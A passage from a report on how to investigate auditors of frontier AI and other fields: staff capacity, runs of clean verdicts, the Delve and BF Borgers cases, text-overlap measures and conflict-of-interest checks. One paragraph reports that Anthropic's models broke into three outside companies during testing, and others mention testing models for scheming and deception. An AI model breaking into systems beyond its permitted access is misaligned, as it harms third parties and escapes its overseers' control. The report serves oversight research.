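
In the fourth step, the investigator must estimate how many matches to expect by chance. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the record has 60 engagements, each on a different system, and that six of these systems later have serious incidents. An auditor that did 30 of the engagements should match about three incidents even if incidents occur at random. It has about a 10% chance of matching five or more, so five matches would be weak evidence against it. An auditor that did only six engagements should match fewer than one incident on average, and has only about a 1% chance of matching three or more. Three matches for the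 small auditor are therefore more surprising than five for the large one, although a ranking by number of incidents would put the large auditor first.

For a match to be evidence about an audit's quality, the auditor must also have tested the model before the incident and examined the relevant type of risk. A data leak, for example, doesn't show whether an audit of biological risks was done well.

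### Hours per engagement

The capacity test checks whether an auditor has enough staff to do the work it claims to have done. For example, a hypothetical auditor with four staff who each work 1,600 hours a year has 6,400 staff hours. If it completed 320 engagements last year, its staff had an average of 20 hours per engagement to read the evidence, run or repeat tests, question the developer's staff and write a report.

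Twenty hours is very little compared with recent frontier AI work. METR had three people on site for six days to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, which is about 144 hours at eight hours a day. Apollo is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, and they could spend up to 3,200 hours there, assuming the same 1,600-hour year.

The calculation overstates the time available because staff also train, travel and look for clients, and understates it if the auditor uses subcontractors or automated tests. An auditor that runs the same test suite on every model could honestly produce a set of scores in 20 hours, but would struggle to review a developer's safeguards properly in that time. The investigator should therefore calculate hours separately for each type of work, then ask the auditor for staff lists and time records.

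The accounting firm BF Borgers is a real example of an auditor with far too much work for too few people. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2024), charged the firm and its owner, Ben Borgers, with fraud. It found that 369 clients had used the firm's audits and reviews in public filings between January 2021 and June 2023, and that the work fell short of professional standards in at least 75% of those filings. In its order, the SEC counted at least 1,625 affected filings, including 1,039 quarterly reports and 336 annual reports. Staff had copied working papers from earlier engagements and changed the dates. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and both accepted permanent bans from practising before the SEC.

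Anyone could have seen part of the problem earlier. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of US public companies. Its *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) lists 80 clients and three engagement partners, who lead individual audits, for 2019. By the 2021 inspection, the firm had 168 clients and four partners, an increase from about 27 clients per partner to 42. Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* (2024), a commentary by former PCAOB official Chris Vanover, reports that Borgers was personally responsible for 141 client filings in one year. If he worked 1,600 hours that year, all on those filings, he had about 11 hours for each.

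An annual average also hides the busiest weeks. BF Borgers' *Form 2 Annual Report Form* (2024), which lists each client and the date of each audit report, covers the year to March 2023. About a third of its first 37 entries are dated between 29 and 31 March 2022. This clustering is not suspicious in itself, because filing deadlines push every accounting firm's work into the same weeks, but it leaves even less time for each audit. About half of the 37 dates fall before the year the form covers, so the form also needs checking against other sources.

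Sources can disagree about both the number of clients and the number of partners. In Ervine's *Audit Quality* (2024), Bob Dow of the law firm Maynard Nexsen describes BF Borgers as having had 300 public company clients at one point, 10 certified accountants and one partner who could sign opinions. The client numbers are easy to reconcile because the PCAOB counted clients on one date, while the SEC counted all clients over two and a half years. The difference in partner numbers is harder to reconcile and matters more, because 168 clients works out to 42 per partner if there are four partners, but 168 if there is only one.

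Overload also occurs without fraud on this scale. Vanover cites PCAOB orders against two larger firms, Marcum and Withum. One Marcum partner oversaw 75 clients, which would leave about 21 hours for each in a 1,600-hour year. A Withum partner worked about 100 hours a week for two weeks. Vanover describes these as excessive workloads and doesn't accuse either firm of inventing audits. A low number of hours per client shows that an auditor probably could not have checked much, but it doesn't show why the auditor took on the work.

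Checking BF Borgers against a foreign regulator's decisions would have given a warning, though a late one. The *Enforcement Report* (2024) from CPAB, Canada's audit regulator, came out 18 days before the SEC charged the firm and describes measures with deadlines starting in November 2023. The French version, CCRC's *Rapport de renforcement réglementaire* (2024), lists a ban on taking new Canadian public clients and an order to end two audits.

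Comparing the firm's opinions with corrected accounts might have found nothing. In all ten of the firm's audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2021, the firm had too little evidence to support its opinion. But the inspectors classed none of the ten opinions as incorrect, a label they use when an inspection leads a company to restate its accounts. They often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong, because they see the auditor's papers but not the company's books. If an auditor approves accounts without checking them properly and the accounts happen to be accurate, there is no later correction to compare with the opinion. The same is true if an auditor approves an AI model without testing it properly and the model happens to be safe.

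### Long runs of clean verdicts

An auditor that never finds anything wrong may not be looking. How suspicious a clean record is depends on how often an honest auditor would find something. If 20% of honest audits yield an adverse finding, an honest auditor has about a 1.2% chance (0.8^20) of 20 clean audits in a row and about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of five in a row. Five clean reports from a new auditor are therefore not unusual.

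The 20% is invented, and the result is very sensitive to it:

| Share of honest audits with an adverse finding | Chance of 5 clean audits in a row | Chance of 20 clean audits in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% |
| 20% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 17% | 0.08% |

We have no reliable figure for frontier AI in the left-hand column. The table of 2025 and 2026 engagements contains one verdict coded as adverse, one coded as mixed and many that are blank or still pending. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public analysis of the quantity and quality of audits, which could eventually supply that figure. Auditors could also help by disclosing their failures. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) recommends this for the carbon credit market, along with disclosure of auditors who work repeatedly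 for the same client.

Deficiency rates are unstable even in a profession with regular inspections. The PCAOB reports how many of the audits it inspects are deficient, meaning the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Accounting Today's *Trump Media's Accounting Firm Has Audit Deficiency History* gives a 2022 rate of 66% for BDO, a mid-sized accounting firm. The PCAOB (2024) found 25 of 29 inspected BDO audits deficient in 2023, or 86%, and the PCAOB (2026) found 10 of 29 deficient in 2025, or 34%. Changes in audit quality may explain some of this movement, but the PCAOB also picks audits partly by risk and varies the mix from year to year, so it warns against comparing years or firms.

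How bad BF Borgers looks also depends on the firm it is compared with. Withum's deficiency rate in 2022 was 80%, according to Accounting Today. At that rate, ten deficient audits out of ten would occur about 11% of the time, so the 2021 inspection alone is weak evidence that BF Borgers was worse than Withum. Accounting Today's *SEC shuts down auditor BF Borgers* reports that inspectors found all 11 audits they reviewed the following year deficient. At an 80% rate, 21 out of 21 would occur less than 1% of the time. These percentages are rough because the inspectors did not choose audits at random, but the second year made the evidence that BF Borgers was worse much stronger.

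Easy clients can give an auditor a clean record even if it has done nothing wrong. If careful developers prefer a strict auditor because they expect to pass, that auditor may end up with the cleanest record in the market. Chance matters too. If 5% of audits end in an adverse verdict, an auditor has a 36% chance of returning 20 clean audits in a row. Difficult clients can also make an auditor's record look worse. About 84% of BF Borgers' clients traded outside the main stock exchanges, and small audit firms often have high deficiency rates, so comparing it only with large firms would have been unfair.

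A narrow scope can also produce a long run of clean results. Suppose that an honest audit of five claims has a 20% chance of an adverse finding, and that each claim is equally likely to fail, independently of the others. An honest auditor that examines only one of these claims per engagement then has a 41% chance of 20 clean results in a row. An auditor may also report problems privately and let the developer fix them before the final report. Its published verdicts will then all be clean even if its drafts contain many findings, so the investigator should ask for the drafts.

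The calculation also assumes that the audits are independent. If the 20 audits cover four snapshots of each of five models, and the snapshots of a model pass or fail together, the record contains only five independent results and the probability goes back up to 33%.

The investigator also has to consider the auditor's whole record. An honest auditor with 100 audits and a 20% adverse rate has nearly a one in five chance of having 20 clean audits in a row somewhere in that record. Someone who finds such a run and ignores the other 80 audits will greatly overstate the case against the auditor.

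Comparing two auditors on the same work avoids many of these problems. Suppose, again with invented numbers, auditors A and B examine the same 12 claims and disagree on eight, with A more lenient each time. If they were equally lenient overall, each should be the lenient one in about half of the disagreements, and the chance of it being A in all eight would be 0.5^8, or about 0.4%. Easy clients or an unknown base rate can't explain the gap, because both auditors examined the same claims. However, the auditors could have had different access, or B could be too harsh. Such pairs are also rare in frontier AI. METR and Apollo both tested GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, but Apollo looked for scheming and sabotage, so the investigator would first have to find questions that both answered.

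### Public verdicts under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, provides much better data for comparing verdicts. The largest platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The platform must publish the report, so anyone can list each auditor, platform and opinion without relying on leaks or press releases. The platforms also face largely the same legal duties, so an investigator can compare how different auditors judged the same duty.

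The small number of platforms limits what this can show. An auditor with four platforms produces four overall opinions a year and needs five years to reach 20. Those 20 opinions cover the same four platforms five times each, so they are far from independent. Comparing conclusions on individual duties gives more data, but a platform may fail several duties for the same reason, such as a weak compliance department.

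A published name may also reveal little about who did the work. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warned that subcontracting, broad business portfolios and tight deadlines could dilute the audits, and that traditional audit firms might reduce them to a standard routine. If two large firms hire the same specialist to examine platforms' algorithms, their opinions may agree because one small team wrote both technical sections. Terzis and colleagues also point out that the law requires platforms to assess their risks but doesn't prescribe a method. Two auditors can therefore reach different opinions because the platforms gave them very different assessments to check.

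### Screening many auditors at once

If an investigator checks enough auditors, at least one will probably show a result that would be unlikely for any single auditor. Suppose a regulator screens 40 honest auditors, each with 20 audits and a 20% adverse rate, and flags every auditor with no adverse verdicts. Each auditor has about a 1.2% chance of such a record, so the regulator should expect about 0.5 false alarms and has about a 37% chance of at least one. If it then announces that the flagged auditor's record had only a 1.2% chance of occurring, the statement is true but misleading because it omits the 39 other auditors screened.

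To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 40 at about 5%, the regulator would have to raise the threshold for a flag from 20 clean audits in a row to 30. Few auditors of frontier AI have done 30 engagements, so this threshold would hardly ever flag anyone. The regulator could instead keep the threshold at 20 and treat a flag only as a reason to look further.

The probability that a flagged auditor is honest depends on how many auditors approve everything, so it isn't the 1.2% either. If two such auditors join the 40 honest ones and each auditor has done 20 audits, the screen flags both and on average about 0.5 honest auditors, so roughly four in five flags are correct. With five audits each, it flags the same two and about 13 honest auditors, so only about one flag in eight is correct.

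These figures are based on the assumption that an auditor who rubber-stamps systems never reports a problem. An auditor who knows about the screen could add a minor adverse finding to every fifth report and pass easily. The investigator therefore has to record how serious each finding was and whether it had consequences for the developer, such as a delayed release or a safeguard that had to be repaired.

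Anyone who publishes a screening result should state how many auditors they checked, which tests they ran and what threshold they set beforehand. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a striking result is unusual or just the most extreme of many ordinary ones.

### Matching auditors to overstated carbon credits

In studies of carbon credits, researchers started from known failures and traced them back to the auditors. The owner of a project such as a protected forest sells credits for emissions that the project supposedly avoids. A registry issues the credits after an auditor checks the claim. The project owner chooses and pays the auditor.

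Cary Coglianese, a law professor, and Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, looked up who had audited 95 projects registered with Verra, the largest voluntary registry. They chose forestry, rice-growing and cookstove-distribution projects that Verra or peer-reviewed research had already identified as seriously overstating their credits. They published the results in a 2025 report and summarised them in an editorial in *Science*. According to their figures, as reproduced in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, 21 of 33 Verra-approved auditors (64%) had taken part in at least one of 305 audits of these projects.

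The researchers wanted to know whether one or two bad auditors were behind the scandals. Coglianese stresses in *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, a podcast interview from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, that the 95 projects do not represent the whole market. The 64% figure therefore doesn't mean that 64% of auditors do poor work, or that auditors miss 64% of problems. Transparency International U.S. uses it to support a claim of "extensive audit failure", but a sample of known failures can't support a claim that broad.

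Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* objects that the researchers picked their 95 projects from 2,485. It adds that just four auditors performed most of the project validations in which reviewers had identified problems. This is compatible with the researchers' count, because 21 auditors can each have been involved at least once while four performed most of the validations. But Verra's figure doesn't show that those four were worse than the others. If four auditors of average quality perform 60% of all validations, they should account for about 60% of the bad ones.

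To settle this, an investigator would need the total number of audits each auditor performed, including audits of sound projects. A hypothetical auditor with 30 overstated projects out of 600 has a failure rate of 5%, while another with 5 out of 20 has a rate of 25%, although it appears on the list of failures far less often. The comparison should allow for the type of project, since some types are much harder to judge.

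The large number of audits also makes the count of 21 less striking. If all 33 auditors had done equal amounts of work and chance alone had distributed the 305 audits among them, any given auditor would have had less than a 0.01% chance of doing none of them, so nearly all 33 should have appeared. Twelve did not, which suggests that the work was uneven, perhaps because auditors specialise by region or project type. The 33 also exclude auditors that had already left Verra's list. The study is therefore good evidence against blaming one or two firms, but it does little to show that the failures were evenly spread.

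An overstated project also doesn't prove that its auditor failed to check it, because the auditor may have carefully applied a bad rule. The auditors' trade association replied that its members assess whether a project follows the registry's rules, and that the registry is responsible for the credits' integrity. Coglianese and Giles answer that registries and sellers promote the audits as a guarantee that credits are real. They say they don't blame individual auditors and see a structural problem, because every auditor depends on the party it examines.

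### Irregular and the test incidents of 2026

Matching incidents to auditors in frontier AI has turned up one recurring name, the security testing firm Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs. Meta and Google each named it as the testing partner in an incident during a test of their models in 2026. An investigator who read only one company's disclosure would not see that the two shared a supplier.

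Anthropic's incidents may or may not belong on the same list. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, report that Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies after a contractor made a mistake with a testing environment. They don't name the contractor, so we can't confirm from their article that it was Irregular. The record should list the contractor as unnamed until Anthropic or the contractor identifies it. Recording a guess would raise the count from two matches to three, and a reader could easily mistake the third for independent confirmation.

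Even the two named matches are hard to interpret without knowing how much of this work Irregular does. Two randomly chosen incidents would both involve it 25% of the time if it ran half of all comparable tests, but only 1% of the time if it ran a tenth of them. A firm that runs the most realistic and demanding tests might also have more incidents than an equally careful firm that only asks models written questions.

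The matches do show that two developers shared a possible point of failure. If both tests used the same equipment, settings or procedures, one mistake could affect every client, including those that have not noticed anything. The practical next step is to list all of Irregular's engagements, including its 2025 test of OpenAI's o3, and find out which used the same set-up, who configured it and who was supposed to monitor it. The developers may turn out to bear much of the responsibility.

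The matches do not show that Irregular was captured or that it approved anything without checking. The incidents concern how someone ran a test, not what the tester concluded, and they embarrassed the developers. To support either accusation, the investigator would need evidence about Irregular's verdicts, such as a serious result that it softened or a test that it reported but never ran.

The list of incidents also has gaps. Freedman and Hadfield point out that nobody detected Anthropic's incidents when they happened, and that the public knows about them only because the company reviewed its records and chose to publish. (Freedman runs Fathom, which advocates independent verification, so he has a position to defend, but the point holds.) A testing firm whose clients disclose their mistakes will have more matches than one whose clients don't. Before comparing testing firms, the investigator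 should therefore ask every developer whether it has searched its past test records, and mark those that don't answer as "not disclosed".

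## Reading audit reports for signs of copied or missing work

An investigator who suspects an auditor of approving systems without checking them should compare several of its reports. A copied report can look convincing until another client's report turns out to contain the same findings. The most instructive recent case comes from data security rather than frontier AI and concerns Delve, a US start-up that sells software to help companies pass security examinations.

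### The allegations against Delve

Many of Delve's customers wanted a SOC 2 report, which companies show to their own clients as proof that they protect data. The company being audited describes its systems and security measures, called controls. An independent accounting firm then designs tests of those controls, records the results and writes an opinion. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

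In *Delve*, a post from March 2026, the pseudonymous DeepDelver (2026) accused the company of writing the accountants' part as well. DeepDelver claimed to work for a former Delve client and relied on a spreadsheet that had been public in December 2025 and linked to hundreds of draft reports. The post links to copies of both the spreadsheet and the drafts, so others can repeat the counts.

The collection contained 575 files: 81 forms for ISO 27001, an international security standard, and 494 SOC 2 reports, including 259 of Type II. DeepDelver searched the SOC 2 reports for a clumsy sentence about software that scans devices and found it in 493. An ungrammatical sentence about security policies appeared in 492. DeepDelver singles out the report on Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a listed company, as different. Duos Edge had written its own description of its systems, but its report still had the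 same controls and auditor's conclusions as the others.

The figure of 493 is weaker evidence than it looks because the sentence comes from the part the client is supposed to write, and a client may properly use a template for that. A search for one sentence also can't show that the rest of the text matches. The 494 files don't represent 494 different clients, because some were trial runs with entries such as "sdf" for the company's name, and at least one company had several drafts.

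The accountants' part is more incriminating. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports listed the same tests with the same results, and all said the auditor had been unable to test the same four controls. For three of these, the stated reasons were that the client had had no security incidents, no significant staff changes and no departing customers. The fourth was cybersecurity insurance. The reports said it couldn't be tested because no cyber incident had occurred, but an auditor can check insurance by reading the policy. The sentence about security incidents was missing the same verb in all 259 reports.

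DeepDelver concedes that 250 companies might all have avoided a security breach, but that none of them lost a customer is much harder to believe. If 90% of companies would keep every customer during the period, the chance of all 259 doing so would be 0.9^259, or about one in 700 billion. If the share were 99%, the chance would be 7%, but few markets are that stable.

The timing also looks wrong, because some drafts contained the auditor's opinion and test results before the client had supplied a description of the company, a network diagram or a signature. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises further allegations that some conclusions existed before the audit period ended and that reports rated controls as effective without evidence of access reviews, logging or incident response tests.

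DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's clients over the previous six months used one of two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001. The SOC 2 drafts came with Accorp's licence number filled in. One draft had the cover of a third firm, Accorian, but Accorp's number under the opinion. DeepDelver calls Accorp and Gradient "certification mills" that operate from India behind US mailing addresses. The addresses matter to Delve's clients if it promised them US firms, but an auditor's location isn't evidence of whether it tested anything.

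### Delve's denial and later developments

Delve denied the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it gives auditors access to a client's evidence and that customers receive a draft to edit. It says licensed auditors then test the controls independently, and they alone issue the final report. Delve also argues that overlap in structure and language "is expected" because many clients adopt the same fixed set of controls, and that the auditors provide the templates.

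Shared wording alone is weak evidence of copying, because two honest reports on one standard will share its definitions, its list of criteria and many descriptions of routine tests. The shared standard is a much weaker explanation for the four untestable controls, because no standard can determine whether a particular company lost a customer last spring.

Delve could still reply that these sentences were placeholders, which the auditors replaced after testing. DeepDelver anticipated this defence and compared drafts with the final reports that clients had published. For Ziina, one of the clients, the only difference was Accorp's digital signature. DeepDelver claims that the same is true of every other company in the spreadsheet but gives only a few examples. DeepDelver also has a stake in the dispute, as an unhappy customer whose employer, by DeepDelver's own account, adopted policies it knew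 to be inaccurate. Someone independent could repeat the comparison on 30 final reports drawn at random.

Delve's position shifted in early April, when its chief executive, Kaushik, wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free repeat audits and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". He still described the posts as a mix of fabricated claims and data taken out of context, and blamed an attacker who had bought Delve's service under false pretences and copied internal data. In an earlier email, which DeepDelver reproduces, he had said the spreadsheet was exposed through human error. Both explanations could be true, and in both he treats the spreadsheet as Delve's own, so there is little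 reason to suspect a forgery.

Other companies have distanced themselves from Delve. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Delve's other founder described as "parting ways". According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the clients Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced that they were moving to rival platforms. These commercial reactions don't confirm the allegations. Development Corporate, a business blog, repeats DeepDelver's claim that a whistleblower later supplied much more material, but the claim adds little until someone else has examined that material.

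The evidence that Delve's system produced drafts with ready-made conclusions is therefore strong. It is still disputed whether the accountants tested the controls before signing. If they did, the approvals were not rubber stamps. Scape, one of Accorp's clients, says in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* that its controls exist independently of Delve, and notes that Accorp had been through peer review under the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Scape still arranged a new independent review.

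### The accountancy institute's alert

In peer review, accountants from outside a firm inspect a sample of its work. On 13 May 2026 the AICPA sent its peer reviewers a *Reviewer Alert* (2026) with an article on SOC 2 work. The alert's contents list gives engagement hours as a risk factor, so the institute is encouraging reviewers to consider whether a firm had time to do the work, a check similar to the capacity test.

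Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that the AICPA was worried about firms that sign large numbers of SOC 2 reports with the help of outside software platforms and don't adapt the work to each client, which results in identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures. Such an engagement is "nonconforming", meaning that the firm did not follow professional standards in some material respect. The article doesn't mention Delve, and the journal had already published a warning about "fast and easy" SOC reports on 1 February, before DeepDelver's post.

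Shared wording may be harmless boilerplate, but under the alert, clients with different risks should not all receive the same risk assessment. The AICPA also warns that inspecting a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If timelines look unreasonable or other warning signs appear, reviewers may select several engagements, often about five, led by different partners. They compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's, focusing on the parts that require judgment about the particular client.

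A reviewer who reads five of a firm's reports will probably catch wholesale copying but miss occasional copying. Suppose a firm copies half of its reports from one template and the reviewer picks five at random. The reviewer needs at least two copied reports to see the match, and has an 81% chance of getting them. If the firm copies only a tenth of its reports, the chance drops to 8%. A clean peer review therefore gives limited reassurance about any particular report, especially if the review took place before the alert and the reviewer read only one SOC 2 file.

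A firm that fails its review may have to revise its quality controls or pay an outsider to review finished work. The AICPA's staff planned to start identifying upcoming reviews of firms with SOC 2 work on 1 June and to contact the lead reviewers early. In some cases a specialist also rechecks the reviewer's conclusion. METR and Apollo Research aren't accounting firms and don't belong to this system, but an investigator can apply the same method to their reports.

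### Measuring how much two reports share

Comparing two reports by eye is slow and unreliable. DeepDelver found that a longer company name or a larger logo pushed the text onto different pages, so near-identical reports looked different. Software can ignore the layout and compare the words.

The comparison has four steps:

1. Convert both reports to plain text, and replace names, dates and addresses with neutral markers.
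2. Split each text into every run of, say, five consecutive words. "The auditor inspected the access log" contains two such sequences, one starting at "The" and one at "auditor". Count each distinct sequence once.
3. Remove the sequences that also appear in the public standard.
4. Divide the number of sequences that the reports share by the number of distinct sequences in the two reports together.

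The result is the Jaccard index, which runs from 0 for no shared sequences to 1 for identical sets. If A and B are the two sets of sequences, the formula is:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Copied findings are much easier to detect when text from the standard is removed before two reports are compared. Suppose two reports have 10,000 distinct sequences each, of which the same 8,000 come from the standard. The reports share 1,800 of the remaining 2,000 sequences if the auditor copied most of its findings, and 200 if it wrote them separately. With the standard's text included, the overlap is 98% in the first case and 82% in the second, but with that text removed, it is 90% and 10%.

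| Scenario | Text compared | Shared sequences | All distinct sequences | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied findings | Whole report | 9,800 | 10,200 | 0.96 |
| Copied findings | Without the standard | 1,800 | 2,200 | 0.82 |
| Separate findings | Whole report | 8,200 | 11,800 | 0.69 |
| Separate findings | Without the standard | 200 | 3,800 | 0.05 |

Even the honest pair scores 0.69 when the standard is included, and an accuser could present that score as alarming. The two scenarios are easy to tell apart when the standard is excluded.

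The investigator has to identify the boilerplate to remove from an outside source, such as the published standard or other auditors' reports under it. Removing every sentence that appears in most of the suspect auditor's own reports would also delete the evidence of copying, such as DeepDelver's sentence about scanning devices, which was found in 493 of 494 files.

No particular score proves copying, so the investigator should first score pairs of reports by other auditors on the same standard to see what is normal. The investigator should then score each part of the report separately, because a high score is more serious in the auditor's results than in the client's description, where it suggests that clients used a template. Two reports on the same client in successive years will naturally share more than reports on different clients. A large collection also produces some high scores by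 chance, since 494 reports make 121,771 pairs.

Light editing can hide a lot of copying. Changing one word breaks all five of the five-word sequences that contain it. If someone copies a report and changes every twentieth word, a quarter of its sequences no longer match and the index falls from 1 to 0.6. A language model can rewrite the whole text in seconds and bring the index close to zero. Text comparison therefore mostly catches careless copying, and a low score doesn't show that a report is original.

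### Stronger signs than shared wording

In a copied report, facts are harder to disguise than phrasing. Each sign below can have an innocent cause, so the investigator should ask the auditor about it before drawing a conclusion.

- Identical errors. Two people can independently choose the same standard phrase, but they rarely leave out the same verb or put the same wrong licence number under an opinion. The shared error proves a common source text, which may be an honest template with a typo in it. An error about the client, such as another company's name or a product it doesn't have, is much worse.
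- Impossible dates. An auditor can't know in June how a control performed in July, or test a model version that didn't yet exist. File histories can reveal this even if the printed dates look right. Staff at BF Borgers changed the dates on old working papers, for example. A single wrong date may be a slip, so the investigator should look for a pattern.
- The same sample sizes everywhere. An auditor who draws 25 items has about a 72% chance of catching a fault that affects 5% of them, whether the total is 1,000 or 100,000. A standard sample size can therefore be sensible. It becomes suspicious when a client with only 12 employees supposedly had 25 employee records tested, or when a high-risk client gets no extra testing.
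- Claims without matching tests. According to DeepDelver, Duos Edge's report claimed to cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy as well as security, but it contained tests only for security. The reader can check this by listing the claims and finding a test for each.
- No stated limitations. Every current audit of frontier AI takes something on trust. If the auditor mentions no missing evidence, no restriction on access and no untested question, then either the auditor or an editor has left something out.
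- No failed test. A clean result may be correct, but an examination of dozens of controls or hundreds of model runs usually finds at least a minor exception. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, advises that "zero incidents" across dozens or hundreds of organisations should make readers curious rather than comfortable.
- No evidence that the developer did not supply. An auditor who saw only the developer's summary can check whether its argument holds together, but not whether it left out a bad result. Better evidence includes tests that the auditor ran, raw logs that it selected, and interviews with staff whom it chose.

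Several signs may have the same cause. For example, a bad template can produce identical errors, fixed sample sizes and a missing limitations section, so the investigator shouldn't count these as three independent pieces of evidence.

### Checking two frontier AI assessments

METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in October and the automated research section in November. Apollo's public entry on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is far shorter, with a date, a scope, the model version and a one-line finding. The table shows how far a member of the public can apply each test to METR's reviews and Apollo's entry.

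| Sign | METR on Anthropic's August risk report | Apollo's entry on GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical errors | Checkable against METR's other reviews of Anthropic's reports | Too little text to check |
| Impossible dates | Checkable, with one apparent oddity | Publication date only |
| Same sample sizes | Mostly irrelevant, since METR reviewed a written argument | Needs the full results |
| Claims without matching tests | Checkable claim by claim | Scope given, but not the individual tests |
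| No stated limitations | Absent: the October reviewers disclosed their narrow evidence and Anthropic's veto over publication | Present in the short entry; the full report may differ |
| No failed test | Absent: METR doubted one of Anthropic's claims in November | Can't be judged from a comparison with other models |
| No evidence from outside the developer | Present in October, when the reviewers used only Anthropic's internal report | Absent: Apollo tested the final checkpoint itself |

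METR began work on its October review earlier, under the older access terms, which explains the seemingly odd gap of only five days between Anthropic's announcement of METR's new access and the review.

METR's longer assessment also shows one of the more serious signs, since the October reviewers had only the evidence Anthropic gave them, while Apollo's one-line finding rests on tests Apollo ran itself. The length of a published assessment is a poor guide to how independent the checking was. METR's reviews are easier to judge, though, because readers can follow the argument and see where METR disagreed. In November, METR disputed the developer's conclusion about the early warning threshold, which an auditor copying the developer's conclusions would have had no reason to do.

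Apollo's entry contains too little information to justify suspicion or trust. Apollo found no evidence of substantially higher risk than in comparison models, but it could have reached that finding with hundreds of careful tests or a few easy ones. The investigator should ask for the full report, the number of runs, the comparison models and examples of failures. The same applies to a short passage on outside testing in a system card. The developer publishes the card and may have cut the evaluator's caveats or reused last year's paragraph, so missing or repeated text may not be the evaluator's fault.

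Apollo lists essentially the same finding for GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 Sol in July. This may simply mean that it ran similar tests on two similar models, though in a SOC 2 report a repeated conclusion about two clients might be a warning. Evaluators have good reason to reuse a test suite, because they can't tell from different tests whether a new model is more deceptive than the last one. The method description, list of scenarios and number of runs may therefore properly be the same in both reports.

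Test results for two models should differ even if the models behave alike. Suppose an evaluator runs a test 1,000 times on each of two models, and both deceive the user 3% of the time on average. The two counts have about a 5% chance of matching exactly, so a single match is weak evidence of copying. The chance of ten such tests all matching is less than one in a trillion, so the obvious explanation would be that someone had reused the old results. The investigator should also compare the records of individual runs, because two models will almost never produce the same long series of answers word for word, even if their average scores agree.

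## Checking conflicts of interest

An auditor can write a fresh report for every client and still have reasons to be lenient with a developer. An investigator looks for those reasons by comparing the auditor's disclosures about its interests with other records.

### Comparing the disclosure with other records

The check has six steps:

1. Obtain the disclosure. It may be a section of the audit report, a checklist attached to it, the auditor's conflict-of-interest policy or the contract itself. Keep the questions as well as the answers.
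2. Read the tax filings. A US nonprofit's annual return, Form 990, shows its revenue, directors, best-paid staff and largest contractors. The public copy usually leaves out donors' names, but private foundations have to list their grants in their own returns, so searching those for the auditor's name can identify some donors.
3. Read funding announcements, looking for developers that invested in the auditor and for the auditor's donors who also invested in a developer.
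4. Trace employment histories through staff pages, personal websites and the lists of contributors in system cards.
5. Search for commercial partnerships between the developer and the auditor, including the auditor's parent company.
6. Mark each tie as "disclosed", "omitted" or "not asked".

An undisclosed tie is "omitted" if a question on the form covered it and the auditor left it out of the answer, and "not asked" if no question covered it. An omission counts against the auditor, while a missing question is mainly the fault of whoever wrote the form. An investigator who confuses the two could accuse an honest auditor of hiding something.

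A US nonprofit with an extension can file its 2026 return as late as November 2027, which is too late to help anyone judging an audit this winter. Private companies such as Goodfire don't publish a comparable return, and their funding announcements rarely give the size of each investor's stake. In both cases, the investigator should ask the auditor directly and record any refusal.

The record of each tie also needs a date, an amount and the role of the person concerned. The role matters because a lead auditor who owns shares in the developer can influence the verdict, while a former employee of the developer who maintains the auditor's servers probably can't.

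### AEF-1 and stricter proposals

Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors.

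The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman examined the standard in a two-part critique. The second part, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), quotes or describes the clauses that matter most here:

- Payment. Under clause 2.2, the developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". An ordinary fee may be compatible with this, so the investigator still has to find out how much of the auditor's income comes from the developer.
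- Equity. Clause 2.4(3) requires disclosure of equity stakes, including a stake that the developer's competitor holds in the evaluator. The standard also deals with shares that a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant owns directly. Bak-Coleman objects that it is too lenient about other relatives, friends and colleagues.
- Employment. Clause 2.4(5) has a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Former jobs, past consulting and pending job offers fall outside it.
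- Disclosure. Clause 2.4 requires the evaluator to have clearly disclosed potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. This could cover ties that no specific question mentions, but the evaluator decides what is relevant.

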